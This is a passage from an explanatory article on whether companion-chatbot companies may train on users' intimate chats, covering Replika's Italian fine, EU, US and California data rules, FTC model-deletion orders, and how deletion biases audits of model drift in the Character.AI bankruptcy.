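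Italy's action against Replika did little to settle whether companies may train on chats. In February 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million because the company had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no effective age checks. The authority then opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model.

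### The rules in force

Several laws now cover parts of this process.

| Rule | What it requires | Where it falls short for companion chats |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Explicit consent, or another specific exception, to use data about health or sex life | Companies must recognise such data in ordinary conversation |
| US children's privacy rule, with amendments binding since April 2026 | Parental consent for under-13s' data, and separate consent before giving it to others to train AI; no indefinite storage | Does not cover ages 13 to 17 |
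| California's training-data law, since January 2026 | A public summary of sources, collection dates, processing and any personal information | A high-level summary is enough |
| EU AI Act, for new general-purpose models since August 2025 | A public summary of training content, including whether it contains user interactions | No breakdown by type of conversation |

Neither summary would reveal that a tenth of users wrote most of the romantic chats, or that a reward model was trained mainly on hearts. In the European template, developers state whether they trained on interactions with their models or other services, and describe those services in general terms. An honest answer could show that companion chats were used to train a general model, which is more than most users know.

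Regulators can also require companies to destroy models. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models and algorithms built with data from children under 13. An earlier order against the photo app Everalbum covered models built with users' biometric data. Jones sees these as precedents for Character.AI, and the states cite such cases too. The Consumer Federation of America also raised model deletion in a letter to the judge, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

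The precedents are useful but limited, because each order binds only the company it names. The FTC also obtained them in its own cases, whereas a bankruptcy judge has to consider what creditors are owed. A model trained for years on chats from millions of people is also harder to separate into lawful and unlawful parts than one built from a single children's programme. If the company can't show which versions used minors' chats, the court has to order it to delete either too much or too little.

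The European Data Protection Board has concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because people can sometimes extract the data from it. The board lists deleting the model among the possible remedies for unlawful training, but data protection authorities have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

### Deleting chats and checking for drift

Deleting intimate chats protects the people who wrote them, but it also removes evidence of what a model learned. People who ask for deletion probably aren't a random sample. Suppose 5% of 100,000 conversations ended in regret, and users delete 30% of those but only 2% of the rest. Of the 96,600 that remain, 3.6% ended in regret, so the product looks safer than it was.

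The company can correct that figure without keeping the deleted text if it counts conversations by model version, month and type of problem before erasing them. It should merge any group so small that its count could identify someone. But because the company chooses the categories in advance, a later auditor couldn't use the counts to look for a harm nobody had thought of.

Auditors don't always need real conversations, since they can compare Tobias's old and new versions on invented chats. The company has to keep its old models for this, but they may have memorised personal data, and a deletion order might require it to destroy them. A regulator could let the company keep a sealed copy for testing only.

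Auditors still need real logs to measure how often something happened to users, and they need many of them to measure rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% of conversations, an auditor would need a random sample of about 12,000 from each version. That is a lot of private material to store, though far less than the chat histories of 21 million accounts. European law could permit keeping such a sample, because it allows longer storage for research and statistics with suitable safeguards, and limits the right to erasure where deletion would seriously impair that research.

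It would be reasonable to ask users separately whether an independent auditor may keep their chats for a fixed period, and to ban training on those chats. Users who agreed would be a selected group, like the donors in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the company could compare them with everyone else on age, usage and number of deleted chats to estimate how unrepresentative they are.

The choice is more urgent for Character.AI, whose announcement leaves open what will happen to the minors' data that stays with the bankrupt company. Destroying that data quickly would protect the children from another sale. But it would also make it harder for the states to establish whether the models going to Smirks and Pangs were trained on those chats, unless an independent expert first compares them with the company's training records.
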